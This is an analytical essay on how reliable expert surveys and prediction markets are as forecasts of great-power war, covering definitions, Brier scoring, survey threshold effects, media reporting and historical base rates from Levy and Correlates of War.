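# How much weight do expert surveys of great-power war probability deserve?

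## What is being predicted, and how can a probability be checked?

In expert surveys of great-power war, scholars, officials and think-tank analysts say whether they expect the strongest military powers to fight one another within a stated number of years. Newspapers and policy papers quote the results widely. In late 2025 the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, ran such a survey, and more than 40% of respondents expected another world war within ten years (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026, *Welcome to 2036*). How seriously to take that result depends on what respondents meant by a world war and on whether anyone can check forecasts of such a rare event.

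### Great powers, wars and world wars

A great power is a state with military reach and interests well beyond its own region. Today that usually means the United States, China and Russia, though some lists add others. Levy (1994), in *Great Power Wars, 1495-1815*, also requires that other states perceive the country as a great power. *Conceptual and Operational Rules for Major Powers*, a review of the scholarly definitions, finds problems with all of these tests. A strict test of reach would exclude Austria-Hungary and imperial Japan, whose interests seldom extended beyond their home regions. Status is an even worse test, because scholars mostly infer it from how a state has already behaved. This is a bigger problem for forecasters than for historians, because forecasters need the list of countries in advance.

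The lists differ enough to change the count of wars. Levy dates China's great-power status from 1949, whereas the political scientist Kenneth Waltz recognised only the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. The fighting between American and Chinese troops in Korea therefore counts as a great-power war only on Levy's list. The length of the list matters even more for forecasts, because three countries form three possible pairs of enemies and ten form 45. *War between the US and China*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cited a forecast about war between any two of the ten biggest military spenders, and a commenter objected that this covered too many pairs. The ten include India, Japan, Germany and South Korea, so the forecast was a poor guide to the risk of a war between the United States and China.

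Most researchers set the threshold for war at 1,000 battle deaths. The Correlates of War project, a standard source of data on wars since 1816, requires sustained combat between organised armed forces that kills at least 1,000 military personnel within twelve months. Sarkees explains in *The COW Typology of War* that a state counts as a participant in a war between states if it loses 100 people or sends 1,000 into active combat. Levy requires an annual average of 1,000 battle deaths, which is stricter for long wars. A war that killed 1,500 soldiers in its first year and 300 in each of the next four would meet the Correlates of War threshold but not Levy's, because it averaged 540 deaths a year. A great-power war is therefore one in which the armed forces of at least two great powers fight each other directly, rather than just arming each other's opponents, usually with 1,000 or more battle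 deaths.

Neither international law nor conflict research has an agreed definition of "world war", as Muggah (2026) notes in *Has World War III Already Begun?*, a paper for the Toda Peace Institute. He distinguishes several confrontations that happen to coincide from a systemic global war, which requires much more, and concludes that a third world war has not begun. Jo Inge Bekkevold, a China specialist at the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies, is stricter still. His March 2026 article for Foreign Policy, summarised in Hvylya's *Foreign Policy lists four criteria for a world war*, proposed four conditions: most or all great powers fight each other directly, operations are global or span at least two continents, the powers mobilise a considerable share of their resources, and the outcome shifts the balance between them. Hardly any wars meet these conditions besides the two world wars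 and the Seven Years' War. Kimball, in *World War III isn't on the horizon. It has already begun*, requires only scope, interconnection and a clash of major powers across several regions, and concludes that the present already meets that standard.

The Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2035* (2025) defines a world war as a multifront conflict among great powers and sets no minimum death toll. One respondent could therefore say yes while picturing 1939–45, and another while picturing two limited naval campaigns in different oceans. Rao (2026), in *Experts warn of worldwide war amid increasingly intertwined conflicts*, reports one expert's view that a new "world war" might be less violent than those of the twentieth century, which gives the milder picture some support.

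Every war with a million dead is also a war with a thousand dead, so a higher death threshold can only lower the probability, sometimes by a lot. Metaculus is a website that combines probabilities entered by the public. In 2025, 87 forecasters on its question *Will armed conflicts between the United States and the People's Republic of China...* (2021) gave a 49% chance that fighting between the two countries would kill at least 100 people by 2050. The figure for a US–China *war* before 2050 was 15%. A shorter deadline also lowers the probability, even with the lowest threshold. In spring 2026, traders on Polymarket's *US x China Military clash before 2027?* put the chance of any use of force between the two militaries, even an exchange of gunfire, at 7%.

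Past wars give some idea of how steeply the probabilities should fall as the death threshold rises. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) presents a power law with an exponent of 1.53 for wars between states from 1823 to 2003 that exceeded 7,061 battle deaths. In that model, each tenfold increase in the threshold cuts the share of wars exceeding it to about 30% of its previous value, so roughly a quarter of the wars that pass 7,061 battle deaths also pass 100,000, and about 2% pass 10 million. These wars involve states of every kind, though, and two great powers have the means to fight a much deadlier war than most states could.

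Metaculus has the most explicit rule for a war on the scale of 1939–45, and a question on the play-money market Manifold, *When will "World War Three" start?*, reproduces it. The countries involved must hold at least 30% of world economic output or half the world's population, and at least 10 million people, soldiers or civilians, must die. On Metaculus' *Will there be a "World War Three" before 2050?*, some 3,300 forecasters put the probability at 22%, higher than the 15% for any US–China war by the same date. The two figures do not strictly contradict each other, since a war between Russia and NATO might meet the criteria without China. But different people produced them, perhaps at different times, so it would be unwise to read much into the gap.

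Even a rule this careful leaves the starting date open. The Lowy Institute's *Stop declaring World War III* warns against waiting for one recognisable trigger, because fighting in the Middle East already uses up American weapons that other regions need. If separate wars later merge, the Manifold question dates the world war from the first combat in any of them. Traders might therefore learn in the 2030s that the war they were betting on had begun years earlier.

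### From a forecast to a score

A probability forecast attaches a number between 0 and 1 to an event that somebody can later judge to have happened or not. Verbal estimates are too imprecise for this, because people can read the same phrase differently. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, give the example of the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion. The American joint chiefs of staff put its chance of success at roughly 30% but told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance", which he reportedly took to mean something more likely. The share of respondents who say yes to a question is not a probability forecast either, since 40% of them can say yes without any of them putting the chance at 40%.

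Some philosophers and economists, including John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes, doubted that a unique event can have a probability. The usual reply is that every event is unique in some respect, and that its estimated probability depends largely on which past cases one compares it with. The event's frequency in a stated set of such cases is its base rate, which gives a forecaster a starting estimate before considering evidence about the case at hand.

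Good forecasts have two qualities, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies, so about 20% of the things a well-calibrated forecaster calls 20% likely happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that do not. If ten of 100 questions turn out yes, a forecaster who answers 10% every time has perfect calibration and no discrimination. Another forecaster says 40% on twenty of the questions, eight of which turn out yes, and 2.5% on the other eighty, two of which turn out yes. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, but knows something about which events will happen. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that when all the events are unlikely, a forecaster who just repeats the base rate will tend to look better calibrated than one who tries to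 work out the answers.

The Brier score rewards both qualities. For one yes-or-no question, it is (p − outcome)², where p is the forecast probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Evaluators average the scores over questions, and lower is better. The scores for three forecasts of a war are as follows.

| Forecast | Score if no war comes | Score if war comes |
|---|---|---|
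| 2% | 0.0004 | 0.9604 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 40% | 0.16 | 0.36 |

Some studies add the squared errors for "yes" and for "no", which doubles every score. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024), for example, uses a scale from 0 to 2, on which a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.5 instead of 0.25. Anyone comparing scores across studies has to check which scale each one uses.

If the true chance is q, a forecaster who reports p can expect a score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term is due to luck, which no skill removes. The first is smallest when p equals q, so forecasters do best by reporting their honest belief. For rare events, however, the first term can rank a forecast of 0% above one that is somewhat too high. *The problem with the Brier score* gives the example of a true chance of 10%, where a forecast of 0% receives a penalty of 0.01 and a forecast of 25% receives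 0.0225. Most people would consider the 0% forecast much worse, certainly if the event were a war. A logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, would give the 0% forecast an unlimited penalty if war came.

### Why one quiet decade proves little

Suppose one forecaster gives war in the coming decade a 5% chance, another gives it 10%, and no war comes. The first had given peace a 95% chance and the second 90%, so the evidence favours the lower forecast by a ratio of about 1.06. Someone who found the two equally credible beforehand should now be 51% confident in the 5% forecaster. Ten peaceful decades would raise the ratio to only 1.7, and reaching 20 to 1 would take about 550 years of peace.

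A war would be stronger evidence than a quiet decade. It would favour the 10% forecast over the 5% forecast by two to one, enough to cancel about thirteen quiet decades. Quiet decades are stronger evidence against higher forecasts. One quiet decade favours a 5% forecast over a 40% forecast by about 1.6 to 1, and three favour it by about four to one. Even so, the absence of a world war by 2036 would not by itself show that a 40% forecast was foolish.

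*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) shows the same difficulty in the historical record. Large wars between states have been relatively few since 1945, a pattern that scholars call the long peace. The study simulated a world in which the underlying risk of war never changed, and found that the long peace would have to continue for roughly another hundred years before it stood out from chance.

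The alternative to waiting is to ask many questions at once. If events in some class really have a 5% chance each, it takes about 180 independent questions, on average, for the results to favour a forecaster who says 5% over one who says 10% by 20 to 1. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021), which deals with another kind of rare event, examines how often the Brier score can separate rival forecasts when the true chance is 1 in 1,000, using between 2,000 and 20,000 cases. It recommends checking, before looking at any outcomes, whether the expected amount of data could distinguish the forecasts. Great-power war alone would not provide enough data.

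So forecasters' records have to come from related questions, about border clashes, sanctions or missile tests. These questions are seldom independent, since one crisis over Taiwan would affect dozens of them at once. Forecasters also choose which questions to answer, and *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) points out that they can get a better raw score by choosing easier ones. It corrects for this by comparing each person with the others who answered the same question. An average score can also hide weak skill on rare events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of 50 questions with even odds and 50 about rare events with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who is perfect on the rare events but has no skill on the rest scores 0.125. One who has no skill on the rare events but is moderately good on the rest gets a better (lower) score of about 0.10. For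 war forecasts, where skill on rare events matters most, the first forecaster could be the better one.

### Who makes the forecasts

Experts and practitioners are people a survey organiser chooses for their knowledge or position, such as professors of international relations, diplomats, military officers and think-tank staff. They normally answer once, and nobody scores their answers afterwards.

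Superforecasters earn the name through their forecasting scores. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, the research arm of the American intelligence community, ran a series of forecasting tournaments. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, collected over a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers on more than 500 questions. Mellers and colleagues describe how, at the end of each year, the project named the top 2% of forecasters superforecasters and grouped them into elite teams. Many had no professional connection to foreign policy.

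Anyone can take part in prediction markets and open forecasting platforms. On Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay a dollar if the event happens, so a price of seven cents reads as a 7% chance. Metaculus instead combines the probabilities that its users enter. The quality of these numbers varies with the attention a question gets. In November 2025, Metaculus showed a 15% chance of a US–China war before 2050, from 60 forecasters. MetaculusOutlooks and TomL's *Will there be a US-China war before 2035?* (2021) also showed 15%, from 575 forecasters. Together, those figures imply no chance of a first war from 2035 through 2049. Manifold's little-used question on World War Three gave a 60% chance that the war would start before 2036 and a 50% chance that it would start before 2038, which is impossible.

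The public usually sees each of these groups' forecasts as an aggregate, a single probability computed from many people's forecasts. The method of computing it matters a great deal when the event is unlikely. If three people say 2%, 10% and 40%, their median is 10% and their mean is 17%. The Good Judgment Project had most success with a method that takes the geometric mean of the odds, which here corresponds to a probability of about 10%, and then raises that mean to a power estimated from past questions. A power above 1 pushes the aggregate towards 0 or 1, on the reasoning that the group's members together know more than their average suggests. With a power of 1.5, chosen only for illustration, the aggregate in this example would be just under 4%.

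## What do the surveys ask, and what do their percentages mean?

Surveys of foreign-policy experts seldom ask for a probability, so the percentage that newspapers quote is usually the share of respondents who chose a particular answer. Two American think tanks, the Atlantic Council and the Council on Foreign Relations, run the best-known annual surveys. They ask about different events, set different deadlines and allow different answers.

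### The Atlantic Council's questions about the next ten years

The Atlantic Council has surveyed strategists and foresight practitioners, who study possible futures for a living, every year since late 2022. The latest round ran from 14 November to 5 December 2025. Aylward and colleagues report that 447 people from 72 countries answered, about half of them American. Roughly three quarters were men, and a similar share were over 50. *Global Foresight 2036* (Atlantic Council, 2026) lists two respondents from Taiwan, one from China and none from Russia.

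Among these respondents, 41% expected another world war by 2036, 70% agreed that China would try to take Taiwan by force, and 22% expected somebody to use a nuclear weapon. The Taiwan figure does not measure expectations of great-power war, because a Chinese attack would become one only if the United States or another great power joined the fighting. Of the respondents who expected a world war, 43% thought it would probably start over Taiwan or in the East or South China Sea, or about 18% of the whole sample. So most of those who foresaw a Chinese attack either did not expect a world war or expected it to start elsewhere.

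The answers about nuclear use give some idea of what respondents meant by a world war. Even if everyone who expected nuclear use also expected a world war, at least 19% of the sample, or nearly half of those who foresaw a world war, expected one without nuclear use by anyone. In the previous year's survey, the Atlantic Council found that 63% of the people predicting a world war also predicted nuclear use, so 37% did not. Many respondents seem likely to have pictured a war much smaller than that of 1939–45, although a war between nuclear powers on that scale could conceivably stay conventional.

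### The Council on Foreign Relations' questions about the next twelve months

The Council on Foreign Relations asks about a single year in its Preventive Priorities Survey, which Stares describes in *Conflicts to Watch in 2026*. In October 2025 the staff collected suggestions on social media and narrowed them to thirty possible conflicts, which they call contingencies. In November they sent the list to about 15,000 American officials, foreign-policy experts and academics, of whom about 620 replied. Respondents rated how likely each contingency was in 2026 and how much it would harm American interests. The staff then sorted the contingencies into three tiers of priority. No edition for 2027 had appeared by early December 2026.

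The likelihood scale has three steps. "High" means probable to highly likely, "moderate" means an even chance, and "low" means improbable to highly unlikely. Four contingencies could bring the United States into a fight with China or Russia, or at least close to one:

| Contingency in 2026 | Likelihood rating |
|---|---|
| Chinese pressure on Taiwan causes a severe crisis involving the United States | Even chance |
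| Armed clashes between Russia and one or more NATO members | Even chance |
| North Korean nuclear tests lead to an armed confrontation involving the United States and regional powers | Even chance |
| Chinese actions in the South China Sea lead to an armed confrontation with the United States and its allies | Low |

Any of these could happen without a great-power war. A severe crisis over Taiwan might end without any fighting, and a clash between Russian and Estonian border guards would count as a clash with a NATO member. The South China Sea contingency comes closest to fighting between two great powers, and it is the one respondents rated low.

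Some wording also makes it unclear which event respondents rated. The Korean contingency includes a nuclear test, a rise in tension and an armed confrontation involving several countries. If a test had a 50% chance and would lead to such a confrontation one time in ten, the whole sequence would have a 5% chance and belong in the lowest category. Respondents may have thought the whole sequence was as likely as not, or they may have rated only the test, which is the easiest part to imagine.

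On the three-step scale, someone who puts a contingency at 30% has to choose between "improbable" and "an even chance", and someone who says 1% lands in the same category as someone who says 20%. Averaging can also produce a rating that nobody gave. If half the respondents rate a clash probable and half rate it improbable, their average rating is "an even chance".

Taken literally, an even chance of clashes between Russia and NATO in 2026 means at least an even chance over any longer period that includes 2026. Yet in the Atlantic Council's survey a year earlier, only 45% agreed that Russia and NATO would fight directly within ten years. The surveys polled different groups, Russia had stepped up its provocations in the meantime, and "armed clashes" can describe smaller incidents than "direct military conflict". Even so, it is hard to believe that American experts as a group really thought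 the odds of a clash within twelve months were 50–50.

Counting how many contingencies happen is a simple check on the scale as a whole. Respondents rated twenty of the thirty as moderately likely, so if that label means a chance of about 50 percent, about ten of those twenty should happen in 2026. The count will take some judgement, because many contingencies describe an existing conflict getting worse, and it is not obvious how much worse it has to get.

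### Why 41% of experts is not a 41% chance

Someone who answers yes to "will there be another world war by 2036?" presumably puts the probability above some threshold. The natural threshold is 50%, but the form does not specify one. A respondent who thinks the risk is 30%, and finds that alarming, may feel that yes is the more honest answer. The share of yes answers therefore depends on the probabilities people hold and the threshold they apply, neither of which the survey measures.

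A small model shows how much this matters. The log-odds of a probability *p* is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), which is 0 at 50% and negative below it. Suppose that experts' personal probabilities follow a normal distribution in log-odds, with a standard deviation of 1. If the median expert says 20%, about two thirds of the group then lie between 8% and 40%, which is a wide but believable spread. The share who say yes is

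share = Φ(log-odds of the median − log-odds of the threshold),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the median is 45% and people say yes above 50%, about 42% say yes. If the median is only 20% and people say yes above 25%, about 39% do. The two surveys would produce nearly the same headline, although the typical expert in the first thinks war more than twice as likely as the typical expert in the second.

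Running the model backwards gives the median probability behind each published share.

| Share who said yes | Median if the threshold is 50% | Median if it is 25% | Median if it is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (Chinese attempt on Taiwan) | 63% | 36% | 16% |
| 41% (world war) | 44% | 21% | 8% |
| 22% (nuclear use) | 32% | 13% | 5% |

The assumed spread makes little difference to the world-war row, which changes to 39%, 17% and 7% if the standard deviation is doubled. The spread matters more for shares further from half, and doubling it would raise the first Taiwan figure from 63% to 74%. The threshold matters far more than the spread, and nobody knows what threshold respondents used. It could also be above 50%, if people say yes only when they feel fairly sure, and the median would then be higher than the table shows.

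The Atlantic Council supported its finding that 40% of respondents expected a world war by citing Philip Zelikow, a historian and former American diplomat, who had put the chance of "worldwide warfare" at 20 to 30%. With that estimate, Zelikow would have answered no if he took "yes" to mean a chance above 50%, and yes if he took it to mean a chance above 15%. Either way, the survey would have recorded only his answer, not his estimate. An expert who thought the chance was 3% and one who thought it was 45% could both have been among the 60% who did not say yes.

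A yes-or-no question also exaggerates changes of opinion near the threshold. If the median expert's estimate rises from 45% to 55%, the share of yes answers in the model rises from 42% to 58%. The jump would be larger if experts disagreed less. If they all agreed, a move from 49% to 51% would take the share from 0% to 100%.

Answers to agree-or-disagree questions are also hard to interpret as probabilities. The Atlantic Council's figure for Taiwan combines respondents who agree "strongly" that China will try to take the island by force (only 21% in late 2025) with those who agree "somewhat" (about 49%). Someone who agrees somewhat may think such an attempt is 60% likely, or may just consider it a serious possibility. Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement they are given.

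### How steady are the answers?

Each new edition asks about nine of the same ten years as the last, so the percentages should change slowly if they reflect experts' considered views of the next decade. Some have, but others have changed a great deal.

| | Late 2022 | Late 2023 | Late 2024 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | over 160 | 288 | 357 | 447 |
| China will try to take Taiwan by force | 70% | 50% | 65% | 70% |
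| Russia and NATO will fight directly | slightly under 29% | 29% | 45% | not reported |
| Somebody will use a nuclear weapon | – | 37% | 48% | 22% |
| There will be another world war | not asked | not asked | 40% | 41% |
| The world will be worse off | – | 60% | 62% | 63% |

The share of experts who expected an attack on Taiwan was 70% in the first survey, then 50%, 65% and, three years after the first, 70% again on the same question. *Welcome to 2034* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2024) reported the initial fall and suggested that Russia's difficulties in Ukraine or China's economic troubles had made experts more doubtful. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward and colleagues) starts the series at 50% and describes the rise since then as "signaling an increasing likelihood" of an attack.

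Part of the swing came from people who were unsure, as more respondents answered "don't know" in 2023 than in 2022. In late 2023, 50% agreed and 30% disagreed; a year later, 65% agreed and 24% disagreed. Among those who took a side, the share who agreed rose from about 63% to 73%, an increase of ten points rather than fifteen. The threshold effect shrinks the swing further. In the model above, with a threshold of 50%, the shares of 70%, 50%, 65% and 70% correspond to medians of about 63%, 50%, 60% and 63%.

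The larger changes are unlikely to be due to chance. Chance would seldom shift a share by more than about eight points between two random samples the size of the Atlantic Council's in 2023 and 2024. The share for Taiwan rose by fifteen points between those editions, and the share for Russia–NATO war rose by sixteen. The further rise on Taiwan from 65% to 70% and the change on world war from 40% to 41% are small enough to be chance.

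The strangest result is the fall in expected nuclear use from 48% to 22% in one year. The drop is far too large to be chance, and changes in the sample probably do not explain it either. The share of Americans fell only from just under 55% to 52%, and nationality does not seem to matter much on such questions. On world war, for example, 48% of respondents from the Global South said yes, compared with 40% of the others.

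Amy Woolf, a nuclear-weapons specialist whose comment appears in *Welcome to 2036*, suggests that respondents had become less worried about Russia using a nuclear weapon in Ukraine. That fits the fall in the share naming Russia, from 26% to 15%. But the share naming North Korea fell even more steeply, from 24% to 10%, and the shares also fell for terrorist groups, from 19% to 8%, and for Israel, from 12% to 5%. Events in Ukraine do not explain these other declines. Respondents had not become more optimistic in general either, since the shares expecting a world war and a worse world hardly changed. In late 2024, about a quarter of all respondents expected both a world war and nuclear use. A year later, fewer than a quarter expected nuclear use, with or without a world war.

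A change in the questionnaire would produce this pattern. For instance, if the form began asking whether there would be any nuclear use before listing possible users, people might need to feel surer before naming anyone. In the model, raising that threshold from 25% to about 41% lowers the share expecting nuclear use from 48% to 22%, even if nobody's opinion changes. Aylward and colleagues compare the two years without mentioning a change in wording, although the introduction to the Atlantic Council's report says that some questions "differ slightly from year to year". The nuclear percentages also do not seem to all refer to the same set of people. Of the 22% who expected nuclear use, 60% named Russia, which is 13% of the sample, but the stated share of all respondents naming Russia is 15%.

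However, the share who expected the United States to use a nuclear weapon rose from 5% to 8%, which a stricter question would not explain, so some opinions probably did change. But without comparing the two questionnaires, we can't tell whether the fall from 48% to 22% means that perceived nuclear risk halved, let alone actual risk.

The Atlantic Council has acknowledged an effect of this kind before. In late 2022, 3% of respondents expected a terrorist group to use a nuclear weapon within ten years, and a year later 20% did. The first survey's list of answers offered only "other state or a non-state actor", while the second named terrorist groups. People are more likely to think of an option and choose it when they see it listed, and Aylward and colleagues say the change in the list may account for some of the difference.

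The Council on Foreign Relations' survey is even harder to compare over time. Between the 2025 and 2026 editions, the staff dropped six contingencies, added six and significantly revised eight. Clashes between Russia and NATO members were among the additions, so their "even chance" rating can't be compared with an earlier one.

### Asking for a number instead

Asking for probabilities would remove the problem of the hidden threshold. A survey reported by the Open Nuclear Network (2024) did this, asking 110 experts and 41 superforecasters for the probability of a nuclear catastrophe before 2045. The median participant spent nine hours on two questionnaires and wrote around 4,200 words of explanation. The Atlantic Council's respondents, by contrast, tick boxes on a form that also covers cryptocurrencies, water shortages and the future of the European Union.

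Numerical answers depend on the answer format too. In one experiment, members of the public gave very different estimates of the risk of human extinction when asked for odds instead of percentages. A box marked "%" encourages whole numbers, so people who think an event extremely unlikely may type 1 and mean little more than "small". Odds make it easy to write 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times lower. The format should make little difference for events that people think are about as likely as not, but it could matter a good deal for a great-power war in a single year, because many plausible answers are close to or below 1%.

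So a survey of war risk would ideally define the event, ask for a number and let people give small ones.

### From the questionnaire to the headline

Public reports of survey results often change the question. Semafor's headline on the Atlantic Council's 2025 survey was that fears of global war were growing among security experts, but the survey had not asked about world war before, so there was no earlier figure to compare. The headline had some basis, since the percentages for Taiwan and Russia had risen. Semafor also wrote that 45% believed Russia and NATO "will likely" fight, but those respondents had somewhat or strongly agreed that the two would fight, without choosing a probability word.

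Malay Mail (2025), drawing on the South Korean news agency Yonhap, introduced the nuclear results with the phrase "On the likelihood of deployment" and then reported that 24.2% of respondents expected North Korea to use a nuclear weapon. A quick reader would think that experts put the chance at about one in four. In the same survey, 51.6% said that nobody would use one.

News reports can also mistake a question about timing for one about likelihood. The survey behind the United Nations' Global Risk Report of September 2026 asked when the effects of a large war would be felt, and some news reports took the answers to mean that respondents expected one. A respondent can say how soon such a war would be felt while thinking the war unlikely.

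Survey organizers, like journalists, sometimes describe the results in ways that are not outrageous but suggest more danger or more certainty than the answers contained. In its summary of the first survey, the Atlantic Council wrote that "A Chinese military offensive against Taiwan is very likely", because 70% of the experts expected one. Even with a threshold of 50%, the model's estimate of the median probability, based on that share, is 63%, which few people would call very likely. The Council on Foreign Relations wrote in its announcement for 2026 that experts "warn of" a crisis between China and Taiwan, but left out of the sentence that they rated it an even chance.

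### Who answers, and what do they gain by being right?

The Atlantic Council recruits respondents from its own network. *Welcome to 2036* gives the number who replied but not the number invited. The Council on Foreign Relations publishes both numbers, and about 4% of those it invited replied. The other 96% could easily change the result. If 60% of those who replied thought a crisis likely, but only 40% of those who didn't reply would have thought so, the figure for everyone invited would be about 41%. Nobody knows whether the two groups differ, or in which direction. People who worry about conflict may be more likely to reply, but the best-informed officials may be too busy.

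The ordinary margin of error is a minor concern by comparison. For 447 randomly chosen people and a share of 41%, it would be about five percentage points either way. The margin is larger for smaller surveys of specialists. Defense Priorities, another Washington think tank, surveyed 51 Taiwan specialists in 2025, and for 51 randomly chosen people and a share near half, it would be about 14 points either way. But specialists may well know more about the particular question, and there are few enough Taiwan specialists that 51 are a fair part of the field.

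Expertise in one subject does not always extend to the others a survey covers. In late 2025, 58% of the Atlantic Council's respondents expected China to be the world's leading economic power by 2036. Josh Lipsky and Jessie Yin, who work on international economics at the Atlantic Council, wrote in the same publication that the experts were "very likely wrong". They calculated that at 2025 growth rates, China's output in dollars would not overtake America's until 2041. Markus Garlauskas, a former American intelligence officer for North Korea, thought respondents underestimated the danger on the Korean peninsula, because only one of them named it as the likely starting point of a world war. He may be right, but he may also overestimate the danger there because he has spent his career on the region.

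The respondents' nationalities also limit what the surveys can show. Whether China attacks Taiwan depends mainly on decisions in Beijing, but only one of the 447 respondents was Chinese. The Council on Foreign Relations surveys American experts because it aims to rank risks to American interests. Respondents from different regions also differ on where a war would start. Of those in the Global South who expected a world war, 35% thought it would start in the Middle East, compared with 8% of those elsewhere.

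With no scoring, respondents gain very little by being accurate, and most will have forgotten their answers long before the deadline of a ten-year question. Anonymity removes the remaining incentive to be accurate. In the questionnaire for a newer survey, on artificial intelligence and the global order in 2035, the Council on Foreign Relations promises to publish responses in aggregate and to attribute none by name without permission. That protects officials who want to speak frankly, but it also means that the quality of their answers can't affect anyone's reputation.

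Respondents can have other reasons for choosing an answer. When the share expecting an attack on Taiwan rose to 65%, Garlauskas called the result reassuring, because a stronger sense of threat might persuade Taiwan and the United States to invest in deterrence. Anyone who shares that view has a reason to say yes even if they are privately unsure. There is no evidence that respondents do this deliberately, and most probably just give their impression. But unlike forecasters who are scored on outcomes, survey respondents face no penalty for exaggerating.

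### The sponsors' defence

The sponsors can fairly reply that this criticism applies a standard their surveys were never meant to meet. Peter Engelke, introducing the Atlantic Council's report, writes that its central purpose is to provoke deeper thought, and that foresight offers preparation for a range of possible futures "instead of prediction". *Preventive Priorities Survey 2026* (Stares 2025) aims to help American policymakers decide which conflicts most need their attention. Stares argues that officials are often blindsided by crises and later regret not doing more to avert them.

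This is a good defence for the Council on Foreign Relations, because a policymaker deciding which of thirty conflicts to work on first mainly needs them in roughly the right order. If respondents overstate every risk by a similar amount, the order stays the same, even though a conflict rated "an even chance" may really have a one-in-ten chance. In forecasting terms, setting priorities requires discrimination more than calibration. It also requires weighing harm, so an unlikely clash between great powers can deserve more attention than a probable crisis elsewhere.

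The defence works less well for the Atlantic Council, whose results are mostly separate percentages, not a ranking. The Atlantic Council also weakens the defence by presenting the same report online as "The authoritative forecast for the decade ahead", and Aylward and colleagues call the respondents "forecasters", so readers have reason to take the 41% as a forecast.

A more serious argument for leaving such surveys unscored is that people may act on them. After the 2024 survey, Matthew Kroenig, who directs the Atlantic Council centre that runs it, hoped that the United States would strengthen its nuclear forces and so "prove our respondents wrong". If a warning leads governments to prevent a war, the people who gave it will look mistaken, although they may have been right about the danger at the time. But this applies to any published forecast of a preventable event, including those from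 superforecasters and markets.

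## How often have great powers fought, and what does that imply for the next decade?

Great powers fought each other almost continuously in the sixteenth century, but they have not fought each other since the Korean War ended in 1953. A forecaster could use either period to make a starting estimate of the chance of war in the next ten years, and the two estimates would be very far apart. The starting estimate therefore depends heavily on how far back it makes sense to look.

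### Five centuries of great-power wars

The longest record is Jack Levy's list of 119 wars from 1495 to 1975, which Goldstein reprints in full in *Data Analysis 3*. Great powers fought on both sides in 64 of these wars and fought only weaker countries in the other 55. The table sorts the 64 by the year they began. No war since 1975 qualifies, so the last row holds for the whole twentieth century.

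| Period | Great-power wars | Average gap between wars | Great-power wars without the Ottoman Empire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1495–1599 | 27 | 4 years | 16 |
| 1600–1699 | 17 | 6 years | 13 |
| 1700–1799 | 10 | 10 years | 10 |
| 1800–1899 | 5 | 20 years | 5 |
| 1900–1999 | 5 | 20 years | 5 |

Some of the early wars are on Levy's list because of debatable choices. He treats the Ottoman Empire as a great power until 1699 and counts the Thirty Years' War as four wars. But the decline remains without the Ottoman wars, and counting the Thirty Years' War as one war would remove only three entries.

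Great-power wars became rarer, but the worst of them became far deadlier. By Goldstein's figures, great powers lost about 13,000 soldiers a year in the heaviest fighting of the 1520s and more than two million a year in the Second World War. He suggested that a new era may have begun around 1945, in which great-power wars would be even rarer and shorter but more severe.

The Correlates of War data offer a check on Levy's list for the period since 1816. Siverson and Ward (2002), in *The Long Peace*, use them to list ten wars with great powers on both sides. Levy lists nine, and only eight wars appear on both lists. Siverson and Ward include the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, which began before Levy counts Japan as a great power, and a 1938 border battle between the same two countries. Levy includes the foreign intervention in the Russian Civil War, when the Correlates of War project does not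 count Russia as a great power. American troops took part in that intervention, so by Levy's list the United States and Russia have fought a great-power war, though Siverson and Ward write that they never have.

Korea is the last case on both lists, but some scholars leave it out. J. David Singer, who founded the Correlates of War project, limited one study of the post-war peace to what he called the central system. Siverson and Ward point out that in practice this meant the two superpowers and their European allies, which excluded China. In *Is War Declining?*, published in Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, the historian Azar Gat also counts the peace from 1945. Without Korea, the great powers have been at peace with each other for 81 years instead of 73.

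### From quiet years to a probability

Suppose that a great-power war has the same chance of starting every year, and call this unknown chance the annual hazard, λ. The probability of T years without a war is then about e^(−λT), so a long quiet period makes high values of λ hard to believe. How hard depends on what the forecaster believed beforehand. A convenient way to describe those beliefs is a gamma distribution, a family of curves whose shape depends on a number *a*. The smaller *a* is, the more weight the curve gives to very low hazards. Averaging over all the values of λ, each weighted by how believable it still is after T quiet years, gives

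chance of at least one war in the next t years = 1 − (T/(T + t))^a.

With T = 73 and t = 10, the chance of war is about 6% if *a* is 0.5 and 12% if *a* is 1. Both values of *a* are standard choices for someone who wants to assume little. Setting *a* to 1 treats every hazard as equally credible at the outset, which gives high ones generous weight. It also implies a 50% chance of war in the next 73 years, while 0.5 implies 29%. The quiet years can't be used to tell which value is better, so a forecaster who relies on them alone should treat the estimate as uncertain by at least a factor of two.

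More peace lowers the estimate only slowly. With *a* at 0.5, the ten-year chance would not fall to 3% until about 2112.

If the forecaster starts in 1945 but leaves out Korea, the record has 81 years of peace and the chance is still about 6%. Counting Korea raises it to 16%, because each war adds 1 to the exponent, which changes the estimate more than eight extra years of peace do. Starting in 1953 tends to understate the risk because the record then begins just after a war. Starting in 1945 has the same flaw. The next table shows how the estimate changes with longer records, keeping *a* at 0.5.

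| Record | Great-power wars | Years | Chance of war in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 1953 | 0 | 73 | 6% |
| Since 1945, counting Korea | 1 | 81 | 16% |
| Since 1816, Correlates of War | 10 | 211 | 39% |
| Since 1495, Levy | 64 | 532 | 70% |

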